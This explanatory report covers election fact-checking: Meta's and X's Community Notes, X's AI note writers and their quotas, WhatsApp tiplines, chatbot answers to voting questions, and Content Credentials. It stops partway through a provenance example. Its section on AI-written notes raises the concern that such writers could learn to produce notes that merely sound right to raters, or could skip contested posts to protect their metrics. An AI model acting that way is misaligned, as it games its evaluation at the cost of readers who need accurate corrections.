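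The often-repeated figure that Meta publishes only 6% of proposed notes comes from a post by Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, on 10 September 2025. Rosen wrote that more than 70,000 contributors had written over 15,000 notes, with 6% published, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. That is about 900 published notes. By the end of the month, the number published had passed 2,000, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little) on Community Notes ahead of expansion*, so the 6% describes one point in a programme that was growing quickly. A year later, Meta reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, which Mündges takes to mean published notes.

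Mündges compares those 50,000 notes with the 49 million pieces of content that carried fact-checking labels on Meta's platforms in the EU in 2025. The comparison overstates the labels' advantage, since the EU is a bigger market and Meta's software automatically copied each verdict to matching posts. But automatic copying does help when one AI-generated image appears on hundreds of pages. Meta also adds notes to identical or nearly identical posts within the same app, but only if enough contributors agree, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. X goes further by automatically attaching some notes to other posts that contain the same image or link.

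The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote since Meta made the change. They also offer a recent test of human contributors, because Meta told the Oversight Board that, unlike X, it did not plan to let AI accounts submit notes. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, collected 6,519 published notes from the month before the vote, of which about a quarter (1,669) concerned US politics. Some corrected claims by politicians, but many offered opinions or unneeded context, so a count of published notes overstates the number of corrections.

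Meta's notes rarely cover the claims that professionals check. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked up Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% for X's programme. One post without a note was a video about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the fact-checking programme, and that its system is newer than X's. Both claims can be true if volunteers and professionals choose different posts. AFP's choices don't cover everything that matters, but they probably include more consequential falsehoods than a random selection would.

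In September 2026, Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The notes will not be public during the test, and professional fact-checking continues there for now, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*. The Oversight Board had advised Meta not to introduce notes before a major election in countries where its safeguards could not contain serious risks to political institutions. Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO* that it would consider when to delay a launch because of an election. Mündges points out that Meta has not said how quickly notes must appear, or how many false claims they must cover, for the test to count as a success.

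TikTok launched its version, Footnotes, in the United States in 2025 and kept its professional fact-checkers. It said about 80,000 users had qualified to contribute. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check how well Footnotes works because TikTok, unlike X, does not publish its notes or ratings. YouTube announced a pilot of similar notes in June 2024, but Indicator later described the pilot as too small to detect with the naked eye.

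## AI-written Community Notes since September 2025

Unlike Meta, X has accepted Community Notes proposed by automated accounts, called AI note writers, since 2 September 2025. These notes carry an AI label. Human contributors rate them, and the usual algorithm determines which ones appear. *World's First AI Community Note*, by nathanpmyoung, who developed the first AI note to appear publicly, reports that the project's notes drew over 700,000 views in three weeks. By June 2026, one AI writer run by X's team was producing more than half of all published notes.

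### The entry test, quotas and feeds

AI writers connect to X through the AI Note Writer API, which lets outside software fetch posts and submit notes. Anyone with a verified email address and phone number can build an AI writer, using an account that isn't already a contributor. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, describe an entry test based on the account's 50 most recent practice notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. Another model, trained on past ratings, scores how well each note addresses the post's claim and avoids opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of published notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

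None of these checks tests whether a note is true. A note on the blue-ink rumour could pass all three with a working link to the wrong county's rules. Few accounts fail on quality. Of the 65 that began the test, five failed the third check, 13 never submitted 50 notes, and 15 passed but never submitted a note for rating. The other 32 submitted notes for rating, and 19 of them are still active.

After the test, an account's daily quota depends on its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of its notes that X published, minus the number that raters found not helpful, as a share of all its recent notes. The two-week version of this rate leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 5% allows 15 notes a day, 10% allows 50, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers average 1.4% on a similar measure, because X publishes 10.4% of their notes and raters find 9.0% not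 helpful. An AI writer with that record could submit five notes a day.

The quota rises so steeply that a writer whose hit rate goes from 10% to 20% could have 100 successful notes a day instead of five. The quota also makes divisive posts risky to attempt, since a note that gets many ratings but stays hidden lowers the writer's hit rate.

AI writers can only choose posts from feeds based on users' requests for a note and weaker signs of doubt, such as someone asking Grok whether a post is true. Posts usually enter the largest feed first and move into smaller ones as more people question them. Writers must earn access to the larger feeds through good results. The table shows Miller and colleagues' figures for June 2026.

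| Feed | Posts a day | Median age of a post on entry | Share of all post views on X | Share of posts with a published human note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | 0.9% | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 2.4% | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 5.0% | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 8.1% | 73.4% |

The last column is more informative than the 8.1%, which doesn't measure coverage because most of what people view on X isn't misleading. Even the largest feed misses about a quarter of the posts on which human writers got a note published, and AI writers never had the chance to write about those posts.

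### How X's Community Writer works

The Community Writer is X's own AI writer. It uses the same public interface and has the same quotas as outside accounts, and its code is open source.

If someone posts the blue-ink rumour on X, a single user asking Grok about it can be enough to put the post in the largest feed. The Community Writer first uses the post's text, its audience so far and its author's history to estimate how likely it is to get a published note. It drops many posts with too few viewers to supply about ten ratings, in effect the minimum for publication. A rumour about one county's ballots might well be dropped at this stage.

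If the post passes, two versions of Grok search the web and X, and each drafts up to three notes. One version had extra training on notes that people had found helpful. Either can decline to write if the post doesn't need a note or the sources are too weak. The software picks the best draft from each and runs checks that can reject it. One check predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Another compares it with the writer's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures. For posts with pictures or video, a further check compares screenshots of the post and the cited pages. If a note says footage is old, the source must contain exactly the same footage. This is a sensible test for cheapfakes such as the genuine video of ballot boxes with a false caption.

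After submitting a note, the software checks the note's ratings every minute. It can delete the note after as few as three ratings if success looks very unlikely, so volunteers don't spend more time on it. It may also propose a revised note one hour and three hours after submission.

Most posts drop out along the way. These are the figures for the largest feed over four weeks in June:

| Stage | Posts |
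|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Kept after ranking | 116,649 |
| Given at least one draft | 76,787 |
| Given a submitted note | 8,981 |
| Given a published note | 946 |

About one post in 720 got a published note from the Community Writer at this stage. Many of the others presumably didn't need one, since a single user's doubt can put a post in this feed. But the ranking step also discards about a quarter of the posts in the feed that had a published human note.

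### What AI writing added

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones, and used 22% of all ratings. It therefore had almost four times as many published notes per rating as all other writers combined. Its notes received 55% of all views of published notes. On posts where it and another writer both proposed a note that stayed up, its note came first 60% of the time.

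X published 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer arrived. If the number of misleading posts stayed the same and the new notes went to posts with similar audiences, that growth would raise the share of spread averted in the first row of the model's table from 0.8% to 1.5%. The total is still small. Laprevotte counted 91,670 published notes among those written between 10 November 2025 and 30 August 2026, or about 310 a day across X.

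AI writers may not have caused all of the growth. The second scoring model that X added in late 2025 could also have increased the total. Human output may also have fallen. If the Community Writer's share was the same in September as in June, the number of published notes from everyone else had fallen by about a tenth from its level before AI writers began.

### Comparisons with human writers

Miller and colleagues run the programme they are evaluating, so outside analyses of X's public data are a useful check. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 for the R Street Institute, a think tank that argues against European-style rules on content moderation. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of the notes. X published 18.0% of the AI notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Raters found 2.3% of the AI notes not helpful, compared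 with 4.1% of human notes.

Part of this gap comes from what people write about. About 18% of the human notes said that a post was not misleading. X doesn't show such notes to the public, and AI writers can't submit them. Excluding these notes would raise the human publication rate to about 11%. People also write many warnings about cryptocurrency scams, a topic AI writers rarely write about.

Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes more closely by looking at notes on the same posts. From November 2025 to January 2026, their AI writer, which used Grok to search and GPT-5-mini to write, submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on those posts. X published 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones, whereas AI notes had the higher publication rate in Purnell's data. Raters found 1.12% of the AI notes not helpful, against 4.13% of the human notes. The publication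 rate for human notes was twice the rate in Purnell's sample, which suggests that notes on requested posts are published more often, whoever writes them.

The AI writer also started late. It received a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write as soon as they saw it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes collected a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and X's formula holds back notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker tried several ways to correct for this:

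| Notes compared | AI notes published | Human notes published |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.94% | 27.04% |
| Notes written within an hour of each other | 21.58% | 22.79% |
| Scores recalculated from people who rated every note on a post | 2.40% | 1.89% |

The differences in the last three rows are too small to distinguish from chance. The third row covers only 12% of the AI notes, because AI and human notes rarely arrived so close together. The rates in the last row are very low because few people rated every note on a post. Among those raters, the AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score, 0.21 against 0.18.

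Individual ratings favoured the AI more clearly. AI notes averaged 80% helpful ratings from left-leaning raters and 73% from right-leaning raters, compared with 68% and 67% for human notes. But when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they rated the two equally in 71% of cases, the AI note higher in 16% and the human note higher in 13%. The AI writer was therefore about as good as the people who wrote about the same posts, and perhaps slightly better, but its advantage was smaller than a publication rate twice as high would suggest.

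Li and Bakker are not fully independent of X, since they worked with members of its team on an earlier design paper, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025). But they published their code, and the ratings are public.

The most consistent complaint about AI notes is that they are unnecessary. In Purnell's data, raters gave this reason in 51% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes and 42% of those on human notes. One AI note correctly explained the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. Purnell estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours on AI notes they considered unnecessary.

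All of these comparisons measure raters' approval, and none had experts check the facts in AI notes. In Purnell's data, raters marked the note incorrect in 31.9% of "not helpful" ratings of AI notes and 31.6% of those of human notes. The similar rates are mildly reassuring, but raters can miss errors, and software trained to win their approval could learn to write notes that merely sound right.

### Ratings as the scarce resource

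AI can now write far more notes than volunteers can assess. In June 2026, 54% of the notes waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, so they effectively couldn't appear. Some of those notes were on posts that few people saw, and raters may have skipped others.

AI notes use raters' limited attention more efficiently. Purnell divided each group's total ratings by its number of published notes and found 304 ratings per published AI note and 908 per human note. Purnell also estimates that 7,040 neglected AI notes would yield 6,193 more published notes if they received enough ratings. This is probably much too optimistic, because it applies the 88.8% success rate among notes that reached a verdict, which leaves out some 15,500 AI notes that a filter held back because their support was too one-sided. If the filter held back the neglected notes at the same rate, about 1,800 of them would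 be published.

Ratings also limit speed. AI notes in Purnell's data took a median of 6.0 hours to get a verdict, and human notes took 6.3. Only 13% of the AI notes with a verdict got it within two hours. A typical post in the largest feed is three hours old, so even a note written instantly would appear about nine hours after the post, a rough estimate because it adds two medians. That delay is shorter than the median of 15.6 hours before AI writers arrived, and it would put r in the model at about 0.5 instead of 0.2.

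A faster language model would hardly speed up publication. More raters would help, as would showing promising notes to the right raters sooner or requiring less evidence before publication. Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) also named slow publication as a weakness of community-based checking.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a rule for publishing more notes based on the ratings they already have. The rule compares a new note with notes that X published in the past, using four measures for each of the two camps of raters: the strength of their support, the strength of their opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with strongly one-sided views.

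A new note "beats" an old one if it does at least as well on all eight. Suppose that X once published a note with moderate support from six raters in camp A and five in camp B, and very little opposition. A new note with stronger support from both camps, at least as many raters of each kind and no more opposition would beat it. The rule publishes a note that meets four conditions:

- It beats at least five notes that X published.
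- No note that X's raters found not helpful beats it.
- Its total support equals about eight typical ratings.
- It would still pass after one more strongly negative rating from either camp.

Laprevotte tested this rule by replaying the ratings on 857,256 notes in the order they arrived. The rule would have published 69,074 of the notes that X published and 35,945 that X did not. Adding those 35,945 to X's selection would increase published notes by 39%. For notes that both published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours.

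To test quality, Laprevotte used ratings from people whom X had shown notes at random. These raters found the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 90.8% for all of X's published notes. The added notes therefore seem helpful, though slightly less so than X's average note.

The rule would do little for notes that nobody rates. The added notes had a median of 50 ratings, so most had already attracted attention and fell short for other reasons. The rule would also make it easier to get bad notes published. In simulations, five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of their targets published, compared with 4.0% under X's core model alone. But one account could suppress only 5.6% of its targets, down from 24.4%. A stricter version brings the 17.7% closer to 4.0%, but it adds only 19,927 notes and saves ten minutes.

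An offline replay cannot show what would happen after publication. A public note reaches people who would never have rated it while it was hidden, and their ratings could confirm or reverse the decision to publish it. Of the extra notes that the rule published in the replay before their status locked, 34% no longer passed its test when the status locked. Raters and manipulators might also behave differently once they knew the rule. Only a live trial could show whether the extra notes reduce the spread of false posts.

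### Collaborative Notes

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes. When a contributor with a strong record flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Others rate it and can suggest changes, and the software may then produce a new version.

In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions of AI-written collaborative notes produced by 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts. Notes tended to improve with revision, and suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were among those linked to the largest gains. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period.

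A lack of ratings is probably a large part of the reason. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters across all their versions, while other AI notes had 12 and human notes 23. Each new version also starts with no ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying earlier ratings forward. The people who took part were mostly experienced and had more polarised rating histories than other raters, so they may be a poor guide to what the wider community would accept.

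Of the posts with a collaborative note, 76.5% had no other proposed note, so the feature does reach different posts. This could increase coverage if more of these notes appeared, but it could also mean that the posts are harder to correct or that fewer people care about them.

### A few operators and many volunteers

In November 2025, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of published notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and it describes the operators as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. X is probably the largest operator. The Community Writer uses several accounts, and a month later it alone wrote 52% of published notes.

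This makes the supply of notes fragile. If X switched off the Community Writer just before an election, or a change to its model made it worse, about half of the published notes could disappear. Human writers might replace some of them, but not immediately.

Ratings also give little protection against gaps in the software's coverage, because raters can block a slanted note but can't supply a missing one. If the Community Writer's ranking model consistently overlooked false posts from one side, each published note could still be fair, so finding the problem would require comparing the posts it skipped with the posts it covered. The Community Writer's open code makes this comparison easier, and human writers can fill gaps they notice. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* suggests that people are particularly useful for breaking news, niche subjects and posts whose meaning depends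 on how readers will take them.

There is conflicting evidence on whether AI writers discourage human ones. The programme was losing volunteers before AI writers arrived. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* found that 67% of people who wrote their first note in January 2024 wrote another within four months, but only 54% of those who started in February 2025 did. *@Grok Is This True?* describes research in which note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch. In Purnell's data, human notes then held steady at roughly 54,000 to 70,000 a month, while AI notes grew from 93 in September to 8,109 in February.

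In June, 42% of posts with a published note had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note, liked it and felt no need to write another. But some contributors may never have seen the post, and others might have written a good note if the AI note had not appeared first. X could test this by randomly delaying AI notes on some posts and counting how many human notes appeared. The test would be worthwhile because contributors who publish a first note are more likely to write again, and AI writers may be taking the easiest opportunities from newcomers.

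### Political and election posts

In Purnell's data, X published 15.8% of AI-written notes about politics and 5.7% of human-written ones. For war and conflict, the figures were 13.2% and 7.1%. Purnell sorted notes by keywords, so the categories are rough, and they don't separate elections from other politics.

One plausible reason for the advantage is tone. Among "not helpful" ratings on all subjects, 21% of those on AI notes cited argument or bias, compared with 33% on human notes. Another is that AI notes cover easier posts. AI writers have a strong incentive to avoid posts on which the two camps will disagree, and the Community Writer rejects drafts that it predicts will fail. A high publication rate on political posts may therefore partly reflect the hardest ones being left out. For example, the software might skip a claim that an election was stolen even when it has the evidence to correct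 it.

Notes can also mislead people without being approved. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note wrongly saying that a new MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston came from 2017. The note never passed the rating process, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted, CJR reported. The AI writer eventually corrected itself. Raters also stopped AI notes that called Donald Trump a private citizen or said his presidency had ended in 2021. When more notes are proposed, contributors have more unapproved ones to screenshot, and in the last days of a campaign a false draft could spread well before anyone corrects it.

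## Newsroom tools, tiplines and chatbots in everyday use

People who write Community Notes need sources and often cite articles by professional fact-checkers. Slightly fewer organisations now produce those articles. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism centre at Duke University, counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped publishing. The decline is small compared with the earlier growth from about 180 projects at the end of 2016, and the remaining projects cover 116 countries and 70 languages.

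Most fact-checking teams are small. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) covers 141 organisations that follow the network's code of principles. About 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and three-quarters had a budget under $500,000. In 2025, 38% of them cut full-time staff and 23% added some. The survey took place in February 2026, so it probably misses organisations that had already closed.

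Output seems to have fallen too. Ryan (2025) reported in *2025 census* that the number of fact-check articles fell by about 6% in the first part of that year. The share of organisations that checked elections and political claims fell from 96% in 2024 to 88% in 2025, though this may only be because so many countries voted in 2024.

### After Meta's American partnership

Meta used to pay American organisations to rate posts on Facebook and Instagram, and it labelled the posts they found false. On 7 January 2025 it announced that it would replace this programme in the United States with user-written notes, according to the Associated Press' *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025). Worldwide, Meta's programme supplied an average of 45.5% of fact-checkers' revenue in 2024 and 34.3% in 2025. TikTok's share also fell, from 11.9% to 5.1%. Logically Facts,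 an Irish organisation, stopped publishing after it lost funding from both companies.

American fact-checking largely survived 2025, with the number of US projects falling from 65 to 61. The loss of the labels probably matters more for elections. Americans now see a correction on a false Facebook post only if volunteers have written a note and enough of them agree on it. Mündges reports Meta's claim that more than 200 million people in the US saw a note in July 2026, but that figure would include someone who saw only one note, about a celebrity.

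Fact-checkers elsewhere could lose the same income. Of the 85 organisations that told the International Fact-Checking Network how much they depend on Meta, 38% got more than half their revenue from it. Meta is testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries and hopes they will eventually make its fact-checking programme there unnecessary, though it has given no timeline, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Oversight Board objected that notes are not an adequate replacement, partly because they often rely on fact-checks. If Meta's payments stop, the volunteers who write notes will have fewer fact-checks to cite.

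### Four days for a new check

In the 2022 US midterms, the median fact-check came out four days after the rumour first appeared on Twitter. The figure comes from Wack and colleagues, who searched Google for checks of each of their 135 rumours and found 164 articles about 63 of them. At that pace, a check of Friday evening's blue-ink rumour would appear on Tuesday, two days after the vote.

Fact-checkers addressed 35 of the 60 rumours that began after election day but only 28 of the 75 that began before it. The timing was therefore worse than it appears from the median, because more of their work came too late to inform votes, although claims of a stolen election can also do harm after the polls close.

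The four days include the time before any fact-checking organisation noticed the rumour, and the check itself can be quicker. Henrik Brattli Vold of the Norwegian organisation Faktisk Verifiserbar said in 2024, in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI is already helping fact-checkers*, that a credible and transparent check takes from half an hour to three days. Software could therefore save as much time by spotting rumours earlier as by helping to check them.

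### AI tools in the newsroom

AI is now routine in most of these newsrooms. In the survey for 2025, 53% of organisations had built AI tools into their work and another 28% had tested them. The share that used none fell from 20% to 5% in a year. Research was the most common use, at 77%, followed by translation at 56%. Only 31% used AI for writing or editing, even though software can now draft a complete article.

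The tools work in sequence. Monitoring software collects posts and broadcasts, transcription tools turn speech into text, and other tools detect checkable claims and match them with earlier fact-checks. Full Fact in Britain and Maldita and Newtral in Spain were among the early adopters of AI tools.

Faktisk Verifiserbar mostly checks images and video from conflicts, and much of the work is finding out where and when they were taken. In 2024 it was developing a dashboard with Norwegian universities. A journalist would drop in a video, and the software would help pick a frame for a reverse image search, read any text in the frame and search for it, and identify objects and the distances between them. The team also had ChatGPT write the code for a map of the footage the team had checked from the war in Gaza. This was much faster than building the map without AI, but staff had to check every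 point by hand because the model sometimes invented details.

Fact-checking tools work less well in smaller languages. At Myth Detector in Georgia, staff label a Facebook post as false and software then looks for similar posts. This could be very useful, because some political campaigns there had moved from public pages to individual accounts that are hard to monitor. But the tool worked poorly in Georgian. It could find posts that mentioned the same politician or news outlet, but not posts on the same theme, so staff still had to read through the matches.

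GhanaFact refused to use AI for the fact-checks themselves. Its editor, Rabiu Alhassan, argued that the tools reflect Western material and miss local nuance in a country with over 100 local languages. ChatGPT sometimes answered in Danish even when used in Norwegian, which has far more text online than Ghana's local languages.

These interviews date from 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. But in the survey for 2025, 37% of organisations still named poor support for languages other than English as a difficulty in using AI, and 49% named high costs. A small team that is losing its grant funding may be unable to pay for a tool that works.

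### How a tipline answers many people at once

None of this software can monitor a private chat. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, which leaves fact-checkers dependent on what users forward. If a member of the neighbourhood group sends the blue-ink message to a tipline, the process runs roughly like this:

1. Software compares the message, by meaning rather than exact wording, with the messages and fact-checks already in the database. For a picture, it compares a digital fingerprint that stays similar after cropping or compression.
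2. If a stored fact-check covers the same claim, the tipline returns it immediately.
3. If not, the software groups the message with other versions of the claim, so that a fact-checker sees one item with 50 requests instead of 50 items.
4. The fact-checker investigates and writes a verdict.
5. The tipline sends the verdict to everyone who forwarded a version, and stores it for the next person who asks.

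Grouping similar messages can greatly reduce fact-checkers' work. In *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms*, Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021) studied Checkpoint, a WhatsApp tipline that ran during India's 2019 national election. It received about 88,000 text messages, which the researchers' software sorted into 20,856 groups. The largest group about the election contained false advice for voters whose names were missing from the electoral roll or who found that someone had already voted in their name. People sent it 2,121 times, in 213 wordings and five languages. Fact-checkers could have answered all of these messages with one investigation and four translations of the result.

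Grouping was also reliable. An Indian journalist reviewed three messages from each of the 559 groups with at least five different wordings, and in 98% of the groups all three made the same claim. But only 257 of the 559 groups contained a checkable claim. Many of the others contained advertising or questions about the tipline. The other 97% of all groups had fewer than five wordings, so a verdict on one of them would probably have helped only a few people.

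Tiplines can also give fact-checkers early warning. Kazemi and colleagues compared the tips with messages from large public WhatsApp groups. Of the 10% of images shared most widely in those groups, around 80% reached the tipline first. Users had sent in 67% of the images shared at least 100 times and 23% of the texts shared that often. Only 10% of these popular texts matched anything Indian fact-checkers had covered in the same period, so fact-checkers who watched only the open platforms would have missed most of them.

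However, a tip only starts a check. About 39% of image shares and 32% of text shares in the public groups came after someone had sent the item to the tipline. In the model, r could have reached those values at most, and only if verdicts had been instant and every later copy had carried a correction. WhatsApp had no way to attach corrections. Kazemi and colleagues point to a proposal in which each phone would compare incoming images with a list of known fakes, without revealing the messages to the company.

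Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, examined 580 text tips that six organisations handled between March and May 2021. The organisations took almost three days on average to reach a verdict on a new claim, and finished about 94% within four days. Claims in English took 2.2 days, and those in Telugu, a language with fewer digital resources, took 3.2. The sample excludes messages that fact-checkers never processed, so these figures understate the wait.

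Two-thirds of these tips received no verdict of true or false. Some were outside the organisation's remit, some lacked evidence either way, and some were too vague to investigate, such as "hospital's negligence". An AI assistant could handle many of these tips by asking the sender what they meant or explaining what the tipline does, but it could do much less about claims for which no evidence exists.

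None of the 451 users had sent tips to more than one organisation. The six tiplines evidently served separate audiences, so a verdict from one could help people who asked another only if the organisations shared it. By 2024, Indian fact-checkers were also running a joint tipline for suspected deepfakes.

The larger limit is that a tipline replies only to people who write to it. Suppose 10,000 people see the blue-ink message in private chats and 100 of them forward it to a tipline. The verdict then reaches 1% of the audience. If 25 of those 100 each paste the answer into a different group of 50 people who all saw the rumour, it reaches about 13%. Shahi and Hale cite research in which WhatsApp users often passed on corrections that came from people close to them. Making answers easy to forward might therefore help a tipline more than producing them an hour sooner.

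### "@grok is this true?"

On X, people can put the same question to a chatbot and get an answer in about a minute. Wack and Warren cite a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Their own dataset of 47,899 requests is a 10% sample of replies that used phrases such as "is this true" in January and February 2026. That implies about 8,000 requests a day, far more than any tipline or newsroom handles.

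War and politics were the largest identifiable subjects, each with about 15% of the posts that people questioned. The classifier relied on keywords and could not assign a subject to 41% of the posts. Almost 90% of the requests that Grok answered were about whether a stated fact was true, and only 5% were about whether an image or video was genuine. This may be because few people come across synthetic media, or because few suspect it when they do. About a quarter of the requests were not sincere questions, since some users tag Grok to mock the person who posted.

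Grok declined to give a verdict on only 2% of the posts it answered about. It rated 40% as true and 38% as false, and gave a mixed answer on 20%. An earlier version of Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. When Wack and Warren asked Perplexity to judge a sample of the same posts, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts it could not resolve. Both chatbots may rely on the same web pages, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of accuracy.

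Users can get an answer from Grok sooner than from Community Notes. Among posts that users asked Grok about and that eventually displayed a Community Note, only 6% had the note before the first question, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after that question. But X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high. Demand could well be highest on election night, so many users might lose access while rumours about the count are spreading.

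### Propaganda and voting questions

Chatbots do fairly well against false stories that fact-checkers have already covered. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. One of the latter asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026, six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average. They also failed less often than search engines. A search counted as a failure if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood.

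The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk more than half. This matters because people see these summaries without choosing to consult a chatbot. Google disputed the method, saying such queries are rare and many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links.

The chatbots' results are partly due to fact-checkers' work. NPR describes research in which AI tools made more errors when reliable sources were scarce, and did much better once fact-checking articles were in their training data. Yet only 3% of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network survey had a formal agreement with an AI company. Chatbots may reduce the work that reaches fact-checkers while relying on articles that AI companies mostly don't pay for.

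Errors matter more when the question is how to vote. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a test of seven AI products with real voters' questions. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 5.9% of the answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

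Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. For one Michigan congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the ordinary website. OpenAI also disputed parts of the findings, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Even if Anthropic is right, its objection would not explain Copilot's errors.

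*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots wrote more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots made more mistakes when asked for more detail. They failed to name the congressional district for an address 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Many errors came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-made, so easily produced AI content can also weaken fact-checking by filling search results with bad evidence.

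Chatbots have probably improved since early 2024, when testers in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of the chatbots' election answers inaccurate, but the questions and scoring were different. At the October 2026 rate, a million questions about voting logistics would still produce about 59,000 answers that could mislead a voter. Each would appear in a private conversation, where no fact-checker or note writer can see or correct it. An official election website remains the safer source for a deadline or polling place, and a chatbot could simply send people there.

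### People who do not ask

Demand for this kind of checking is growing. A survey that Schaul and Duncan cite found that two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. In a poll reported by the newsletter Anchor Change, 43% of voters who used AI for political information, or were open to it, said they would use it to check claims.

But people who are willing to check claims may still not doubt a particular post. Wack and colleagues cite a study of the 2016 US election in which fewer than 3% of people who had visited an article containing misinformation also read the matching fact-check. A chatbot removes the effort of finding that fact-check, so the figure should be higher now. But it doesn't make readers suspicious, and they will ask least often about the most convincing fakes.

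For a chatbot, c in the model is the share of viewers who ask it about a post. If 2% of viewers ask and an instant answer stops half of them from sharing the post, the chatbot prevents 1% of the spread. Even that figure is probably too high, because people who doubt a post enough to ask about it were already less likely to share it.

One person's question to a chatbot or tipline can still help others. X uses requests to Grok to pick posts for its AI note writers, and tipline staff learn from requests which rumours are circulating. In both cases, people who didn't ask must wait for a public correction.

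## Provenance standards, watermarks and labels in practice

Provenance systems could reach people who never think to ask about a clip, because the camera or AI program marks each file as it is created, and a platform can turn the mark into a label on upload. In the model of coverage, delay and effect, r is then 1. Marking a file takes almost no resources, so marking can keep up with the number of files without a queue forming.

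Platforms have to read the marks, though, and often they don't. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded AI-generated files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September 2026. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, although nearly all carried a machine-readable mark.

### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials follow a technical standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, teamed up in 2021 to develop the standard, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

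Suppose that a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a queue outside a polling station, using a camera that supports the standard:

1. The camera records statements about the picture, called assertions, such as the camera model and the time.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and adds the hash to the record.
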